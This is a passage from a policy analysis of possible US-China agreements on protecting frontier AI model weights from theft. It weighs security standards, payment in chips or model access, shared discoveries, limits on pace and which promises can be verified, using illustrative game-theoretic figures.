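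Such a standard makes the laggard's decision much easier. With the invented figures used earlier, the SL3 measures block two of the laggard's thefts for every terrorist theft they prevent, while the full package blocks 8.3 for each one. The laggard gains from the SL3 measures if it thinks a terrorist theft would hurt it more than twice as much as its own theft would help. If it also minds the leader's gain, with k at 0.5, the harm must be more than four times the benefit.

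However, an agreement on SL3 would set only a minimum. The leader could still move to SL4 or SL5 for its own reasons, and the laggard's spies would lose their access. To keep that access, the laggard would need the leader to promise not to exceed a maximum, and it is hard to imagine an American president promising to leave labs open to Chinese intelligence. The laggard should value this proposal for the terrorists it stops and assume that its own access may disappear.

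SL3 is meant to stop criminals and terrorists, so it might not stop a small pariah state with skilled government hackers, such as North Korea. Keeping such a state out would take some SL4 measures, which also obstruct the laggard's spies.

That could make stronger security more attractive to the laggard. In the earlier example, the measures beyond SL3 had a threshold of 40, because they cut the laggard's chance of stealing the model by 0.20 and the terrorists' by only 0.005. Suppose they also cut a pariah state's chance from 0.07 to 0.02, and that a theft by the pariah state would hurt the laggard as much as one by terrorists. The threshold would then fall to 0.20 / 0.055, or about 3.6. A laggard with little fear of terrorists might still want the leader at SL4 if it feared what a third government would do with the model. China might fear some governments much more than others, and North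 Korea is its ally.

The tiers are also hard to keep apart in practice, especially for employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors list insider threats and "ideological leaks" among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve. A lab that vets its staff closely enough to catch someone who wants to publish the weights out of conviction will probably also catch some people whom a foreign service has recruited. Hackers are easier to sort by skill, but better AI tools will let criminals do more of what only governments can do today. A standard that keeps criminals out will have to become stricter, and will gradually shut out more of the laggard's spies.

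### Paying the laggard in chips or access

The leader could compensate the laggard for the thefts it gives up. If the compensation is worth C a year, the laggard gains when

(t0 − t1) × H + C > (s0 − s1) × G.

Suppose the laggard thinks a terrorist theft would hurt it four times as much as its own theft would help it, so H is 4G. Under the full package, it gains 0.12G a year from the lower terrorist risk and loses 0.25G from having fewer chances to steal, so any payment above 0.13G a year would make it better off. If the leader would lose G from a theft by the laggard and 4G from a theft by terrorists, hardening saves it 0.37G a year before the cost of the security, which leaves a wide range of payments that would benefit both states.

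Most of that room disappears if the leader would harden anyway. In the earlier example of a leader that acts alone, the laggard's chance of theft is already down to 0.10 and the terrorists' to 0.02. If an agreement lowered these to 0.05 and 0.01, the laggard would lose 0.05G and gain 0.04G, so a payment of 0.01G would be enough. The leader would save only 0.09G and would pay at most that. The laggard therefore has little basis for demanding a large payment, since the leader can get most of the benefit on its own. The laggard has more to offer if the leader is worried about the security of the laggard's own labs, which the leader cannot improve alone.

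#### Chips

Chips are the obvious thing for the leader to offer, since a shortage of computing power holds Chinese labs back more than a shortage of models to copy does. The leader could also license chips in stages and stop if it suspects cheating. But Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks and tightened them in November. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States should not even consider trading better chips for Chinese restraint on open models. They would keep export controls out of the safety talks, and would not use those talks to hold back Chinese AI.

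China may not want the chips that Washington is prepared to sell. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought those firms were probably many years behind. If Beijing is willing to accept slower progress to become independent of American suppliers, an offer of more H200s would do little to persuade it, and Washington would need to offer a better chip.

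Paying the laggard in chips would also raise G, so if it kept spying, it would gain more from each theft than before.

#### Access to restricted models

The leader could also let the laggard use a restricted model to repair its own software. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, it set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to find weaknesses in their systems. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

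Access of this kind would reduce G, because the laggard would no longer need to steal the model to learn what it can do or to find flaws in its own networks. It would also reduce H, because terrorists who got the model could do less damage to repaired networks. The laggard would be safer, but it would also rely less on the leader's security to protect it from terrorists. Whether it became more willing to accept hardening would depend on which reduction was larger.

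The main weakness of offering China access to American models is that a customer can distill a model or learn to use it in attacks. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander want it off the agenda, though they grant that it might help China's defences. As a smaller concession, American staff could run the model and send China a list of flaws in software that both countries use. China could then fix the flaws without access to the model, but American agencies would lose any that they hoped to exploit.

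### Sharing discoveries

Stafford and Trager analyse a related bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They call the pact self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it out of self-interest, without outside enforcement. In a similar bargain over weights, the laggard would give up theft, and perhaps a dangerous line of research, in exchange for discoveries made by the leader's AI in fields such as medicine or energy.

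Discoveries have an advantage over chips as an incentive for the laggard to agree. American companies can't use a chip that goes to China, but both countries can use the same discovery. The leader can also keep sharing discoveries for years, so the laggard always has something to lose by cheating.

How much the laggard stands to lose by stealing depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose the shared discoveries are worth 0.02G a month to the laggard, and it expects the pact to last another five years. Ignoring any preference for having them sooner, the discoveries are worth 1.2G in total (60 × 0.02G). That is more than the G it would gain from one theft, so a laggard that was sure to be caught would not steal. If the leader would notice only one theft in five, the expected loss falls to 0.24G, and the laggard gains by stealing. To prevent that, the discoveries would have to be worth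 more than 0.083G a month, about four times as much.

Stafford and Trager also find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. A narrow gap could prevent a deal because the laggard may prefer its chances of winning, and the leader has less to share that the laggard could not soon discover itself. With a wide gap, the leader may see little reason to make concessions in return for restraint from a state that threatens it so little. Estimates of how far China trails the frontier in 2026 range from about three to nine months, and nobody has established whether a gap of that size would allow a bargain.

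The leader would also have to choose discoveries to share that did not help the laggard build better AI or weapons. Medical discoveries would be safer to share than advances in chip design, but the laggard would probably value them less.

### Slowing the leader

A laggard might accept hardening if the leader limited its pace in return. That limit would address the fear that tighter security locks in a growing American lead, and it would make theft less valuable.

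The laggard in the earlier example was eight months behind and gained a total of 32 from a single theft. If the leader works at half speed for eight months while the laggard works at full speed, the gap narrows to four months. If both then advance at the same pace, a theft gives an advantage that shrinks from four months to nothing over four months, for a total of 8. Halving the gap therefore cuts the value of a theft by three quarters. If terrorists are as dangerous as before, a laggard that put H at four times G would now put it at 16 times G, well above the threshold of 8.3 for the full package.

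Some experimental evidence supports letting the laggard catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between versions with a maximum private risk of 0.6 and 0.9. The experiment used an idealised game, so it is weak evidence of what governments would do, but it gives a leader a reason to worry about a rival that sees no way to catch up except by developing AI unsafely.

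The leader would need a strong reason to accept such terms, because it would give up half its lead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tight chip controls, has proposed agreements on AI safety with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" and some constraints on China's development. MacCarthy and Schonander quote this as an example of what the talks should avoid. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology. A limit on both states would be easier for Washington to defend than a limit on the United States alone, but it would do less to close the gap.

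Hardening could also undermine a limit on pace by making it harder to see who is breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that keep to a pact advance only as fast as safety research allows, at speed g, while a cheater advances at speed 1. If the other firm takes time L to notice, the cheater gains a lasting lead of L × (1 − g). With g at 0.4 and a delay of five months, the lead is three months. They find that with any delay, both firms may still end up racing, even where restraint is also possible. If firms disclose what their unreleased models can do, the delay shrinks and restraint works under more conditions.

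States could therefore combine secret weights with public test results, but disclosure would not remove doubt about whether rivals are rational. *Racing to Ruin* finds that such doubt does more damage than delayed observation, because racing to disaster may then happen in every equilibrium. A leader that expected Beijing to race whatever the danger would have little reason to slow down, however good the test results were.

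### Guarding one's own weights and saying nothing about spies

The two states could each promise to protect their own weights without promising not to steal the other's. Espionage would remain a matter between their intelligence services, as it was during the Cold War.

If the leader will harden its labs anyway, G drops out of the comparison, and the laggard need only weigh the cost of securing its own labs against the benefit. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the laggard cuts the terrorists' yearly chance of stealing its model from 0.10 to 0.01, and that its model would do a fraction f of the harm the leader's model would do. The laggard gains whenever 0.09 × f × H exceeds the yearly cost of the security. It would also protect its companies' closed models and its government's secret ones.

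MacCarthy and Schonander's approach suits such a promise. They borrow the term "parallel" actions from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each side takes a step because it thinks the step wise, whatever the other does. Their precedent is from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. The agreement in Shenzhen on humans and military AI looks similar, as would a joint statement that advanced weights need protection from terrorists.

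An agreement that doesn't mention spying also leaves out the promise a laggard would be most tempted to break. The 2015 pledge on trade secrets ended in accusations that the two countries never settled, and an agreement on weights that banned theft could end the same way, even if both countries had protected their labs well.

Parallel promises may change nothing. If a state does only what it already thought worth paying for, its security may still be too weak to satisfy its rival. The promises also would not cover open models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used the talks to press China to stop publishing weights, Beijing would see it as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry.

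The agreement would also leave stolen copies unprotected unless the two states worded the duty carefully. If each promised to guard every advanced model in its possession, the promise would cover a stolen model without requiring the state to admit the theft. A laggard's intelligence service would have its own good reasons to comply, since it would not want terrorists or a third country to take the model from it.

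### Which promises can be checked

Some security measures can be shown to a rival at little risk. One is a device that limits how fast data can leave a server room, which RAND lists among the measures for SL4. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a 10-terabyte model would take about 116 days to copy out. An inspector who learned the limit would know that the protection was real but would learn little that would help him defeat it. Showing him the rules that trigger an alarm would be riskier, because he would then know how to avoid setting it off.

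| Promise | What a state could show its rival | What the check misses or gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights on an isolated network | The building, its cables and its connections | Misses copies kept elsewhere, and reveals the layout |
| Limit how fast data can leave | The device and its speed limit | Misses other ways out, such as a stolen disk |
| Vet staff | General rules and the share of applicants rejected | Misses recruited employees, and detailed rules would help recruiters |
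| Withstand attack | A pass or fail from outside testers | The testers learn where the weaknesses are |
| Report leaks quickly | The date of the warning, if the model later appears | Misses thefts that nobody notices |
| Stop stealing the rival's weights | Almost nothing | Misses whatever an intelligence service keeps to itself |

Outside testers seem the most promising way to check the higher security levels, because a simple pass or fail reveals no details to the rival government. But a team that can tell whether a lab meets SL4 must be able to attack it as a leading intelligence agency would, and most people with that skill have worked for one. Both governments would have to trust the same testers not to report back to their former employers. A less skilled team would be easier to trust, but its approval would be weaker evidence that the lab meets SL4.

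Even a perfect inspection covers only the places inspectors visit. A lab can keep one copy of its weights behind eight layers of defence and another on a machine a researcher uses for experiments. Inspectors could ask to see every large computer in the country, but neither state is likely to agree, and a machine that only stores the weights needn't be large.

Each state could promise to use the incident channel to warn the other when thieves took the weights of a dangerous model, so that the other could prepare its hospitals, banks and power companies. The laggard would benefit because it would otherwise have no warning, and the promise would be easy to check after a model turned up in public. But the victim would be telling its rival that criminals had a copy of its best model, which the rival might buy from them. A state might prefer to describe the attacks to expect without admitting where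 the attackers got the model.

#### Why honesty about theft goes unrewarded

A state can't prove that it hasn't stolen a model without letting its rival search the computers of its own intelligence services, which hold far more sensitive things than model weights. If the thief releases a product based on a stolen model, the owner may recognise the model from how the product behaves, but the owner has no such evidence if the thief uses the model only in secret.

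False accusations harm a laggard that intends to keep its word. Suppose a state that steals keeps the benefit, G, even if it is caught, and its rival detects one theft in five. The penalty must then be greater than 5G to deter theft. If the rival also wrongly accuses an honest state one time in ten, stealing raises the chance of an accusation only from 10% to 20%, so the penalty must be greater than 10G. An honest laggard would face a 10% chance of that penalty, so its average loss would be greater than the G it gave up by not stealing.

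A laggard should therefore be warier of signing a ban on theft that carries a large penalty than of agreeing to harden its weights, even if it has no plans to steal. The leader gains more from putting its servers out of thieves' reach than from a promise not to steal that it cannot check. A statement that both sides regard model theft as unacceptable would not justify weaker security, but it might still be useful, as Triolo suggests, if it made them more careful about what they did after a theft was discovered.

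### The fear that talking helps the rival

Some Americans fear that cooperation would pass AI capability to China. After the May summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft" and doubted that China was a trustworthy partner. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted details. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue.

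Blumenthal's worry applies more strongly to some subjects than others. Problems that test how well a model can break into software can also be used to train one to do it. A list of a lab's weak points would help anyone trying to steal from it. General security rules are less dangerous to share than advice that engineers have to work side by side to apply, because engineers working together pick up things that nobody meant to tell them. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union but was more guarded about complex systems, which are harder to explain without revealing how the weapons work.

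A narrow agenda reduces the risk. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with three dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. The two sides would compare how they test for and limit these dangers, including ways to "harden attack surfaces". Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that earlier dialogues between Washington and Beijing lasted when meetings were regular, the scope stayed narrow and both sides saw some value in them. One template they use is the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

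A narrow agenda also needs officials with technical expertise. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Officials who can't judge what is sensitive may give away too much or refuse to share anything.

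The fear seems misplaced for the simplest kind of help. Bessent said in May that Washington meant to spread American best practices to the whole world. If Washington publishes its rules for protecting weights from terrorists, Chinese labs will be able to read them whether or not their government signs an agreement.
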